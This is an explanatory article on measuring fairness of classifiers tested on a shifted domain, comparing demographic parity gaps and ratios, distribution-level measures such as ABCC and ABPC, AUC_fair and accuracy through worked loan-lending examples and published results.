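# Demographic parity, AUC-based fairness and accuracy as measures of a classifier tested on a shifted domain

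## Scores, thresholds, groups and test domains

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, usually two, such as disease present or absent. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past cases with known classes. Banks, hospitals and employers use classifiers to make decisions about people, so researchers check the results for differences between groups, such as men and women, as well as for errors. They also test classifiers on data unlike the training data, because a model trained on data from one city or year is often used in another.

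Researchers who study fairness under domain shift often report three numbers for each model. The first is a demographic parity gap or ratio, which compares how often two groups receive a positive prediction. The second is a fairness score based on the area under an ROC curve (AUC), which compares how the model ranks people. The third is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. These measures can favour different models. Someone choosing between two models for a new city may find that one is more accurate and the other is closer to parity, and then needs to know what each number measures and why the results differ.

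### From one applicant to a decision

A bank wants to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. The features are what the bank knows about her when she applies, such as her income, years in her present job and missed payments. The model turns these features into a score, here 0.62, which the bank reads as an estimated 62% probability that she will repay. The bank then picks a threshold and lends to everyone whose score is at or above it. With the same score, she gets the loan if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

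Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, show that if the score is the true probability of the positive outcome, a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors. That threshold is right only when both kinds of error are equally harmful. If the score is the probability of repayment, a bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan should use a higher threshold. A score doesn't have to be a probability. For example, body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, becomes a crude classifier for diabetes risk with a threshold of 30.

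"Positive" means the class the model is meant to detect, which may not be the desired outcome. In the loan example, a positive case is a person who repays. If the bank predicted default instead, a positive prediction would mean a refusal, and false positives and false negatives would swap meanings.

### Two groups in one table

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that an analyst uses to divide cases into groups for comparison. A model can still infer the attribute when it is left out of the features. Barocas and colleagues point out that many features that each correlate only slightly with group membership can together predict it well.

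Suppose the bank tests its classifier on past borrowers, because it knows which of them repaid. It uses 100 borrowers from group A and 100 from group B, with a threshold of 0.5. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, positive prediction (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
| Repaid, negative prediction (false negatives) | 12 | 6 |
| Did not repay, positive prediction (false positives) | 8 | 14 |
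| Did not repay, negative prediction (true negatives) | 32 | 56 |
| **Base rate** | 60/100 = 0.60 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| **Selection rate** | 56/100 = 0.56 | 38/100 = 0.38 |
| **True positive rate** | 48/60 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| **False positive rate** | 8/40 = 0.20 | 14/70 = 0.20 |
| **Accuracy** | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, so it does not depend on the classifier. The selection rate is the share of the group that receives a positive prediction, right or wrong. The true positive rate is the share of people who repaid that received a positive prediction, and the false positive rate is the same share among people who did not repay. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct.

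The classifier is equally accurate in both groups and makes each kind of error equally often in both, yet it selects 56% of group A and 38% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 0.18. The gap arises because group A contains twice as many people who repay.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the term equalized odds for the condition that the prediction is independent of group among people with the same true label. With two classes, this means that true positive rates and false positive rates are each equal across groups, as they are for the classifier in the table.

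Accuracy can also be misleading. A rule that refused everybody would be right about 70 of the 100 people in group B but would identify none of the 30 who repaid. The rarer the positive class, the higher this useless rule's accuracy, which is one reason analysts like to have a measure that treats the two classes separately.

### Every threshold at once

The rates in the table are for a single threshold, 0.5. If the bank lowers the threshold, more people pass, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate both rise or stay the same. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The bank's current threshold gives the point on the curve with a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.80.

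The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses all of this into one number, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. The AUC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a score that puts every positive case above every negative one.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave an example in which one reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Fifty-one patients had a disease and 58 did not, which makes 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient's scan got the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, and the two ratings tied in 310. Counting each tie as half a success gives 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893. The area under the empirical ROC curve, with its points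 joined by straight lines, is also 0.893.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the bank halved every score, the AUC would not change, but at a threshold of 0.5 practically every applicant would be refused. Models with the same AUC can therefore make very different decisions. Fairness measures based on AUC also compare scores in pairs, but they choose the pairs differently. AUC_fair compares a member of one group with a member of the other, whatever their true labels, while other measures compare positives with negatives within or across groups.

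### Holding out a domain

All of this assumes a chosen set of people to test on. In the technical literature, a domain is a joint distribution of features, group membership and true label. In practice, it is a dataset from one place, period or style of image. The model trains on the source domains, and researchers test it on a different one, the target domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a widely used form of the test into the software package DomainBed. They train on all domains but one, measure accuracy on the hidden domain, and repeat with each domain as the target. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training data and makes no special provision for a change of domain. On PACS, a collection of images in four styles (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches),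 ERM reached 97.8% accuracy with photographs as the target and 78.0% with cartoons, and averaged 85.7% over the four targets.

Training must use no data from the target domain. If it can use unlabelled target cases, the problem becomes domain adaptation, which is easier. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation uses only the source domains. Researchers hold out each one in turn to choose a model's settings before testing it on the target.

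That work measured only accuracy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test with groups added in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*. One of their datasets records police stops in New York in 2011. The domains are the parts of the city, the sensitive attribute is whether the person stopped was black, and the label is whether that person had a weapon. The other datasets are photographs divided into domains by range of years, pictures of faces divided by racial group, and handwritten digits divided by colour. The paper reports demographic parity, AUC_fair and accuracy for every model and every target domain, and these measures can rank methods differently. On the faces, a fairness method called FarconVAE did better than ERM on both fairness measures but was more than four percentage points less accurate.

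### What can change between domains

A target can differ from the sources in several ways, and the name for each depends on what changes and on what stays put.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The distribution of the features | The chance of a positive label, given features and group | Incomes rise, but a person on a given income is as likely to repay as before |
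| Label | The overall share of positive cases | The features of cases with a given label and group | A disease is more common in the target region, with the same symptoms |
| Concept | The chance of a positive label, given the features | The distribution of the features | Patients with the same test results recover more often once a new drug arrives |
| Demographic | The share of each group | The features and labels within each group | Women make up more of the applicants |
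| Dependence | How the label is associated with group | Either the group shares or the overall share of positives | Most men photographed in kitchens are not cooking in the source, and most are in the target |

Authors differ on whether a shift must meet the condition in the third column. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, define covariate shift as any change in the distribution of the features. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, add the condition in the table. The stricter definition is more useful. When a disease spreads, its symptoms also become more common. This changes the distribution of the features, so the looser definition counts a single event as both a label shift and a covariate shift. We also need to know what stays fixed to work out how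 a fairness measure will react. Real changes seldom fit one type exactly, and Barrainkua and colleagues think most of them combine several shifts.

Group-conditional prevalence shift also matters a good deal for demographic parity. Base rates change within groups, but the distribution of features for each combination of group and label stays the same. This resembles label shift, except that the base rate can change differently in each group. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) describe a hospital whose model dates from 2019. By 2023, a disease has become much more common in one group of patients and no more common in the other. They assume that within each group, sick patients still look like the earlier sick patients, and healthy patients like the earlier healthy ones.

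Prevalence shift is easy to confuse with dependence shift because both involve base rates, but neither implies the other. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures dependence by the ordinary correlation coefficient between label and group. For the bank's 200 borrowers, with base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, the correlation is 0.30. If both base rates rise by ten points, to 0.70 and 0.40, and the features of repayers and defaulters in each group stay the same, prevalence has shifted in both groups but the correlation is still 0.30. If group A's base rate instead falls to 0.50 and group B's rises to 0.40, the correlation drops to 0.10, so both prevalence and dependence have shifted.

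The correlation can change even when neither base rate does. If group A grows from half of the borrowers to nine tenths, the correlation falls to 0.18. Zhao and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that either the group shares or the overall share of positives stay fixed. But taken literally, their definition counts the ten-point rise in both base rates as a dependence shift, since the base rates changed and the group sizes did not.

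The bigger difference is that group-conditional prevalence shift constrains the features, while dependence shift alone does not. Under dependence shift, paintings can replace the kitchen photographs at the same time as the share of men shown cooking rises. Under group-conditional prevalence shift, the distribution of features within each group and label must stay the same, which can make a model's old scores wrong. Suppose a member of group B has features that implied a 50% chance of repaying when the group's base rate was 0.30. If the base rate rises to 0.50 and repayers and defaulters look as they did before, Bayes' rule puts the chance for those same features at 70%, but a model trained on the old data still gives 50%. Zhao and colleagues assume instead that the chance of a positive label, given features and group, is stable across domains. Unless the features fully determine the label,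 this assumption cannot hold under group-conditional prevalence shift, so a theorem that relies on it does not automatically apply to benchmarks designed around that shift.

It is less clear how often the condition on features holds in practice. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) made it hold by deleting half or three quarters of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. This lowers that group's base rate and, if the deletion is random, leaves the remaining cases representative of the group's positive cases. They also give an everyday example, a disease that becomes more prevalent in one group because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit the group better. This example seems less convincing, because the new criteria may well add patients with milder or different symptoms, which would change the features of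 the group's positive cases.

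## Demographic parity as a gap, a ratio and a comparison of distributions

Demographic parity holds when a model's predictions are statistically independent of group membership. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that every group has the same selection rate. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, note that other authors call this condition statistical parity or group fairness, and that it ignores true outcomes. If base rates differ between groups, even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity. A perfect version of the bank's classifier would select the 60 repayers in group A and the 30 in group B, so its selection rates would differ by 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the imperfect classifier.

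Researchers need only the predictions and each person's group to check demographic parity, so they can check it without true outcomes, for example in a new city where nobody has yet repaid or defaulted on a loan.

A stricter version of parity applies to scores instead of decisions. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) defines demographic parity as independence between score and group, so the whole distribution of scores must be the same in every group. Selection rates are then equal at every threshold. Equal rates at one threshold are much weaker evidence of parity, and much of the dispute over how to measure parity is about whether they are enough.

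### The gap and the ratio

Let r_A and r_B be the selection rates of the two groups. Then

DP gap = |r_A − r_B|

DP ratio = (smaller of r_A and r_B) / (larger of r_A and r_B)

The bank's classifier, whose gap is 0.18, has a ratio of 0.38/0.56 = 0.68. With more than two groups, a common choice for the gap is the largest difference between any two of them. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) likewise uses the worst case for the ratio, dividing the lowest selection rate by the highest. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, but describes this as a research convention with no legal force.

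The ratio comes from US employment law. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) traces it to a 1971 Supreme Court ruling against hiring decisions with a "disparate impact" by race, meaning unintentional rather than deliberate discrimination. In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) published guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is a valid test for the job. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned the rule into a formal definition for computer scientists to apply to data. The legal basis may not last, because the EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White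 House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Published ratios aren't always comparable. The 2022 survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* distinguishes "disparate impact", which always divides the first group's rate by the second's and can exceed 1, from the "p-rule", which takes the smaller of the two possible ratios and is the DP ratio defined above. Disparate impact shows which group has the higher rate, but the reader has to know what a positive prediction means to tell which group is disadvantaged. In the law school data of *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a positive prediction means passing the bar exam, so a ratio below 0.8 is bad for minority applicants. In the same paper's lending data, a positive prediction means default, so ratios above 1 are harmful.

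The ratio also depends on which class the analyst counts as positive, while the gap doesn't. If a model selects 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the ratio of selection rates is 0.50. The same model rejects 98% and 99%, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.99.

### When the gap and the ratio disagree

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, in real cases as well as invented ones. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed photographs of faces to eight AI models that handle both images and text, and asked multiple-choice questions about hiring, crime and health. They counted how often each model gave an answer that disadvantaged the person. The table compares two of their results with those of two invented models.

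| Model | Higher rate | Lower rate | DP gap | DP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Invented model 2 | 60% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3, health questions, by race | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, health questions, by gender | 58.0% | 46.2% | 0.118 | 0.80 |

By the gap, invented model 1 is much closer to parity than model 2, and InternVL3 is closer than Llama. By the ratio, both comparisons go the other way. The reason is a simple identity:

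DP gap = higher selection rate × (1 − DP ratio)

When a model selects very few people, the first factor is small, so the gap is small too, however unequally the model selects from the groups. The identity also shows that the two conventional limits, a ratio of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1, are equivalent only when the higher rate is 50%. The four-fifths rule is stricter below that rate, and the 0.1 limit is stricter above it. For example, selection rates of 90% and 75% satisfy the four-fifths rule, but their gap of 0.15 exceeds the 0.1 limit.

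Neither the gap nor the ratio is the right measure in general. If 1,000 people from each group apply, invented model 1 selects 10 from one group and 20 from the other, while invented model 2 selects 450 and 600. Model 1 has the smaller gap, but model 2 has the ratio closer to parity, at three quarters rather than one half. Khazaie and colleagues report both measures, which seems sensible whenever selection rates differ a lot between models.

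### Small numbers

The ratio is unstable when a model selects few people. Suppose invented model 1 is tested on 200 people from each group and selects four from one group and two from the other. Selecting one more person from the second group would raise the ratio from 0.50 to 0.75, while the gap would only fall from 0.010 to 0.005. If the model selects nobody from the second group, the ratio is 0. If it selects nobody from either group, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, but the gap is 0, which counts as perfect parity.

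A standard approximation shows how much the counts matter. If the model selects a of the n_A people in group A and b of the n_B people in group B, the standard error of the logarithm of r_B/r_A is about

√(1/a − 1/n_A + 1/b − 1/n_B)

The terms 1/a and 1/b dominate when selections are rare, so a large group does little to narrow the interval if the model selects only two of its members. With four selections from one group of 200 and two from another group of 200, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.09 to 2.7. With 120 and 90 selections, the rates of invented model 2, it runs from 0.62 to 0.91.

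InternVL3's result above depends on very few answers. The test set had 171 photographs of Asian people, and six of the health questions had an answer that counted as adverse. That gives 1,026 answers, so a rate of 0.1% is one adverse answer. A second adverse answer would have cut the ninefold difference between the groups to less than fivefold. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives them for the ratio on the Adult dataset of US census records. Under the EEOC guidelines, a ratio below four fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

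The gap is steadier, but it has its own upward bias because it is an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction increase it. If two groups of 200 both have a true selection rate of 50%, the measured gap will still average about 0.04.

### Two objections to the gap

Some researchers skip the threshold and compare average scores:

mean-score gap = |mean score in group A − mean score in group B|

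The mean-score gap is convenient for training because the mean score changes smoothly with small changes in the model, whereas a hard decision stays the same until it flips. Papers use the label ΔDP for both the mean-score gap and the DP gap, so two published values of ΔDP may not measure the same thing.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, argue that neither version measures demographic parity properly. Their first objection is that a gap of zero doesn't imply equal score distributions. In one of their examples, group 0 has four people with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and group 1 has six people with a score of 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so the mean-score gap is 0. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the model selects everyone in group 1 and only one of the five people in group 0, so the DP gap is 0.8.

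The other objection is that the DP gap changes with the threshold. Take four people with scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, who belong to groups 0, 1, 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the model selects one of the two people in each group, and the gap is 0. At 0.6 it selects nobody from group 0 and one person from group 1, and the gap is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, an arithmetic slip. With two people in each group, the gap can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.)

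The same thing happens with real data. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on ACS-Employment, a set of US survey records, to predict whether a person has a job, and penalized any difference between the mean scores of men and women. The means were almost equal after training, but the two score distributions still had visibly different shapes.

### Areas between the curves

Han and colleagues propose two measures that compare whole distributions. One uses cumulative curves. Let F_A(t) be the share of group A with a score of t or less, and define F_B(t) in the same way. The area between the cumulative curves is

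ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

Everyone with a score above t passes a threshold of t, so apart from ties, the difference inside the integral is the DP gap at that threshold. ABCC is therefore the average DP gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the four-person example, the gap is 0.5 for thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45, 0 between 0.45 and 0.55, 0.5 between 0.55 and 0.65, and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10.

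A person with a score of 0.62 passes 62% of the thresholds between 0 and 1, so a group's mean score equals its selection rate averaged over all thresholds. If one group has the higher selection rate at some thresholds and the other group at others, the differences cancel in the mean-score gap but add up in ABCC. In the first example, with the scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, group 1's selection rate is higher by 0.8 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, and group 0's is higher by 0.2 between 0.5 and 0.9. The two areas are 0.08 each, so the mean-score gap is 0 and ABCC is 0.16.

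The other measure uses density curves, which show how thickly each group's scores cluster at each value. If f_A and f_B are the two densities,

ABPC = ∫₀¹ |f_A(s) − f_B(s)| ds

ABPC ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no overlap. A test set gives only individual scores, so Han and colleagues estimate each density by replacing every score with a small smooth bump and adding up the bumps. The width of the bumps affects the result. ABCC needs no smoothing, and its estimation error shrinks faster as the test set grows.

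Both areas are zero exactly when the two score distributions are the same. Otherwise, ABPC does not depend on how far apart the scores are. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, give the example of two groups that differ only around two values, with more of one group near 0.75 and more of the other near 0.9. If the lower cluster moves up to 0.85, ABPC stays the same, but ABCC falls because fewer thresholds separate the clusters. ABCC also depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score halves ABCC without changing anyone's rank. Han and colleagues suggest that a good measure of parity should be unaffected by such rescaling, and of the two only ABPC meets this requirement.

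### How fair models fared under the new measures

Han and colleagues then re-evaluated an ordinary neural network, a regularised model and an adversarial model. The regularised model was trained with a penalty on the mean-score gap. The adversarial model was trained against a second network, which was itself trained to predict each person's group from the score. The results below are averages over ten divisions of the ACS-Employment data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Lower values are fairer.

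| Measure | Ordinary | Regularised | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP gap | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Mean-score gap | 0.067 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| ABPC | 0.422 | 0.224 | 0.037 |
| ABCC | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.010 |

The regularised model does slightly better on both gaps, but the differences are well within the variation between runs. The adversarial model does much better on the two areas. This fits how the methods work. Equal means are enough to satisfy the regularised model's penalty, while the adversarial model's second network can use any difference between the distributions.

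This reversal occurred in only one of the seven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute in the paper's table (the text counts eight). In the other six, the adversarial model had both the smaller DP gap and the smaller ABCC. On ABPC, the regularised model did better in two of those six, but the adversarial model's results there varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

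The new measures had more effect on how large the improvements looked. On the Adult data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, regularisation cut the mean-score gap by 95%, from 0.259 to 0.013, but cut ABPC by only 18%, from 0.986 to 0.806. Han and colleagues conclude that earlier work had underestimated how much parity conflicts with accuracy, because the adversarial models that came closest to parity also lost the most accuracy.

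The measures conflict most sharply in an appendix experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the models predicted whether human labellers had called a face attractive. In one of the two settings, the regularised model reduced the DP gap from 0.442 to 0.021, the best of the three models, but its ABPC rose from 0.467 to 0.657, the worst of the three. Its ABCC of 0.172 was second to the adversarial model's 0.122. The DP gap, ABPC and ABCC each ranked the three models differently, so a claim of "distribution-level" parity is unclear unless it names the measure used.

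### Parity at the thresholds in use

If the bank always lends at a threshold of 0.5, the objection about thresholds matters much less, because the gap at 0.6 describes decisions the bank will never make. A fixed decision rule needs parity only at its own threshold, and the DP gap there measures it directly. The four-person model has parity at 0.5, even though the two groups' score distributions differ.

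Han and colleagues answer that thresholds change in practice. A college admits different numbers of students each year, and a doctor may lower the threshold for a diagnosis if the disease runs in the patient's family. A bank that expands into a new city may well choose a new threshold there. The scores can also matter in themselves. If the bank also uses them to set interest rates, a difference in scores far above the approval threshold still costs some borrowers money.

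De Vos and colleagues accept that thresholds move, but they call ABPC and ABCC "too rigid" because both count thresholds that nobody would use. Their main example is a company that offers discounts to the customers most likely to leave. Its budget changes from month to month, but never stretches to customers with low scores. They therefore start the integral at τ, the lowest threshold that the company might use:

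ABCC_τ = ∫_τ¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

De Vos and colleagues used three datasets to compare neural networks penalised for differences across the whole score distribution with networks penalised only for differences among the top scores. The narrower penalty generally gave a better trade-off between parity and predictive performance in that range. The advantage was largest when the researchers had built a strong bias into the data, and it nearly vanished when the bias was weak. They acknowledge that part of the advantage may come from the choice of measure, because ABCC_τ closely resembles the penalty that their method minimises.

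Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at a few chosen points of the distribution. They work on regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as pay instead of a class, and they note that regulators already use such points. British and EU pay-reporting rules require medians and quartiles, and US lending audits usually compare approval rates at lenders' cutoffs. As the number of chosen points grows, the requirement approaches equality of the full distributions.

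Even over a restricted range, an average can hide one very bad threshold. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, compared two models on the Adult data. An existing method, FairMixup, had an ABCC of 0.066 and their own had 0.072, so FairMixup looked slightly fairer. But at its worst threshold, FairMixup's selection rates for men and women differed by 0.24, compared with 0.14 for the other model. Jin and colleagues had trained their model to reduce this maximum gap, so its better result there is expected, but the example shows that a model can have a lower ABCC and still have a larger maximum gap.

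One proposal is to report the largest DP gap over all thresholds. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect this maximum, but many nearly identical scores can inflate it. On a dataset of bank customers, FairMixup's largest gap was 0.118 only because many predictions were close to 0.02. The proposed remedy is to take the smallest gap within a narrow window around each threshold, and then the largest of those values.

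The maximum gap can also be taken over a limited range of thresholds. If a bank's threshold could end up anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the largest gap in that range is the worst disparity possible. In the four-person example, this largest gap is 0.5, although the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 0 and ABCC is only 0.10.

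## AUC_fair, the chance that one group's score exceeds the other's

AUC_fair does without a threshold altogether. Pick one person at random from group A and one from group B, and compare their scores. AUC_fair is the chance that the person from group A has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC_fair = P(S_A > S_B) + ½ P(S_A = S_B)

S_A and S_B are the two people's scores. In a test set with n_A people in one group and n_B in the other, there are n_A × n_B such pairs, so

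AUC_fair = (pairs in which A is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n_A × n_B)

AUC_fair is 1 if every member of group A outscores every member of group B, 0 if the reverse is true, and 0.5 if members of each group score higher equally often when paired. Like demographic parity, it can be computed without true labels.

### Counting pairs by hand

The four-person example from the previous section has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 in group 0, and 0.45 and 0.65 in group 1. The score of 0.65 exceeds both scores in group 0, while 0.45 exceeds only 0.35. Group 1 has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so AUC_fair is 0.75, even though the DP gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.

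In the other small example, group 0 has four people at 0.4 and one at 0.9, and group 1 has six people at 0.5. The person from group 1 has the higher score in 24 of the 30 pairs, so AUC_fair is 0.80. The mean-score gap was 0 because the one high score offset the four low ones. AUC_fair, like any AUC, depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.80 if the score of 0.9 were 0.51.

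Counting every pair takes a long time on a large test set, since two groups of 10,000 make 100 million pairs. Ranks give the same answer faster. Sort everyone together, give the lowest score rank 1, and let R_A be the sum of group A's ranks. Then

AUC_fair = [R_A − n_A(n_A + 1)/2] / (n_A × n_B)

The subtracted term is the sum group A's ranks would have if group A were ranked alone, so the bracket equals the number of pairs in which group A's member has the higher score. In the four-person example, group 1 has ranks 2 and 4, which sum to 6. Subtracting 3 leaves 3, and dividing by the four pairs again gives 0.75. People with tied scores share the average of their ranks, so each tie between the groups counts as half a pair.

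### From a rank test to a fairness score

The bracketed term in the last formula is U, the statistic of the Mann-Whitney U test, which statisticians use to judge whether two samples come from the same distribution. Hanley and McNeil pointed out that the ordinary AUC is based on the same statistic.

The use of this statistic to measure discrimination goes back to work on regression. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling attribute effect in linear regression*, trained linear models while limiting the effect of an attribute such as gender on the predictions. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, credits them with using the pairwise AUC to compare two groups when the target is a number. The choice suits regression, where there is no positive class and so no selection rate unless the analyst invents a cutoff. (The survey's own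 rank formula leaves out the division by n_A × n_B, so it gives U instead of a probability.)

Calders and colleagues constrained average predictions or average errors, whereas Zhao and Chen (2020), in *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression*, constrained the ranks by requiring U/(n_A × n_B) to lie between 0.5 and slightly above it. One of their datasets has weekly crime rates for 801 Chicago census tracts, which they divided into mostly Black tracts and the rest. The AUC between the two groups was 0.728 in the data and 0.495 in their model's predictions. With Calders and colleagues' constraint on averages, it was between 0.686 and 0.799, depending on the setting. The comparison favours the rank method because the measure used to compare them is the one it optimises. The older method also equalises averages only among cases with similar other features, so it preserves some group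 differences by design.

Zhao and colleagues then applied the measure to classifiers tested on a new domain, and they caution that it differs from the AUC people normally report for classifiers. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2023) defines an AUC between any two subsets of the data as the chance that a random member of the first scores higher than a random member of the second. Under this definition, comparing positives with negatives gives the ordinary AUC, and comparing group A with group B gives AUC_fair. Subsets that combine label and group give the label-based measures, such as xAUC.

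### A curve for telling the groups apart

A graph of the two groups' selection rates shows the exact relation between AUC_fair and demographic parity. For each threshold t, group B's selection rate r_B(t) is on the horizontal axis and group A's selection rate r_A(t) is on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, the point moves from (0, 0), where nobody passes, to (1, 1), where everybody does. This traces an ROC curve with group A in place of the positive cases and group B in place of the negative ones, and the area under the curve is AUC_fair.

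The two groups have equal selection rates on the diagonal. Anywhere else, the curve's height above the diagonal is r_A(t) − r_B(t), which is the DP gap with its sign kept: positive if the model selects more of group A and negative if it selects more of group B. The bank's classifier, with selection rates of 0.56 and 0.38, gives the point (0.38, 0.56), which is 0.18 above the diagonal. Since the area under the diagonal is one half,

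AUC_fair − 0.5 = ∫₀¹ (r_A − r_B) dr_B

The right-hand side is the net area between the curve and the diagonal, counting area above the diagonal as positive and area below it as negative.

In the four-person example, with group 1 on the vertical axis, the curve starts at (0, 0), rises to (0, 0.5), runs across to (0.5, 0.5), rises to (0.5, 1) and runs across to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, as before. The threshold of 0.5 gives the corner at (0.5, 0.5), which is on the diagonal, and the rest of the curve is on or above the diagonal.

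If no scores tie, AUC_fair − 0.5 is the average signed gap over thresholds drawn at random from group B's scores. Drawing them from group A's scores gives the same average. Unlike the mean-score gap and ABCC, which weight all thresholds equally, AUC_fair gives more weight to thresholds where many people's scores lie, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. As with the mean-score gap, gaps in favour of one group can cancel gaps in favour of the other.

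### How much parity at one threshold leaves open

Suppose the model selects the same share p of both groups at the threshold in use, so that the DP gap is 0. Draw a random pair, one person from each group. With probability p(1 − p), the model selects the person from group A and rejects the person from group B, and the person from group A must then have the higher score. With the same probability the decisions are the other way round, and the person from group B has the higher score. In all other pairs the model selects both people or rejects both, and equal selection rates leave open who scored higher. Group A could win all of those pairs or lose all of them, so

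p(1 − p) ≤ AUC_fair ≤ 1 − p(1 − p)

AUC_fair can reach both limits. It reaches the upper one when every selected member of group A scores above every selected member of group B, and every rejected member of group A scores above every rejected member of group B.

| Selection rate in both groups | Lowest possible AUC_fair | Highest possible AUC_fair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
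| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The four-person example is at the upper limit for a selection rate of 50%. The range of possible AUC_fair values is widest when the model selects very few people or nearly everyone, because then most pairs get the same decision. At a selection rate of 10%, the model rejects both people in 81% of pairs, and the order of their scores affects nobody's outcome unless the bank lowers its threshold. In the extreme case, with an AUC_fair of 0.91, lowering the threshold until half of group A passed would still admit only 10% of group B.

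Published results contain milder versions of this. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on photographs, a method called EIIL had a DP ratio of 0.87 on the most recent images, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but an AUC_fair of 0.78.

The same argument works for unequal selection rates. If they are a in group A and b in group B, then

a(1 − b) ≤ AUC_fair ≤ 1 − b(1 − a)

With the bank's selection rates of 0.56 and 0.38, AUC_fair could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.83, so we can't tell from group A's higher selection rate alone whether its members usually have the higher scores.

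### How much an AUC_fair of 0.5 leaves open

The lower limit also restricts the DP gap when AUC_fair is known. Expanding it gives

a(1 − b) = (a − b) + b(1 − a)

The last term can't be negative, so the signed gap a − b is at most AUC_fair. With the groups swapped, b − a is at most 1 − AUC_fair. An AUC_fair of 0.5 therefore guarantees only that the DP gap is at most 0.5 at every threshold.

The DP gap can be as large as 0.5 even when AUC_fair is 0.5. If half of group A scores above everyone in group B and the other half scores below everyone in group B, group A has the higher score in half of the cross-group pairs, so AUC_fair is 0.5. A threshold just above group B's highest score then selects half of group A and nobody from group B, so the DP gap is 0.5 and the DP ratio is 0.

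*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), which examines a New York City law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, constructs an example close to this case. One group's scores cluster around 50, with a standard deviation of 1. The other group's scores form two clusters, around 20 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 10. A cutoff of 55 passes 49.7% of the second group and almost nobody from the first.

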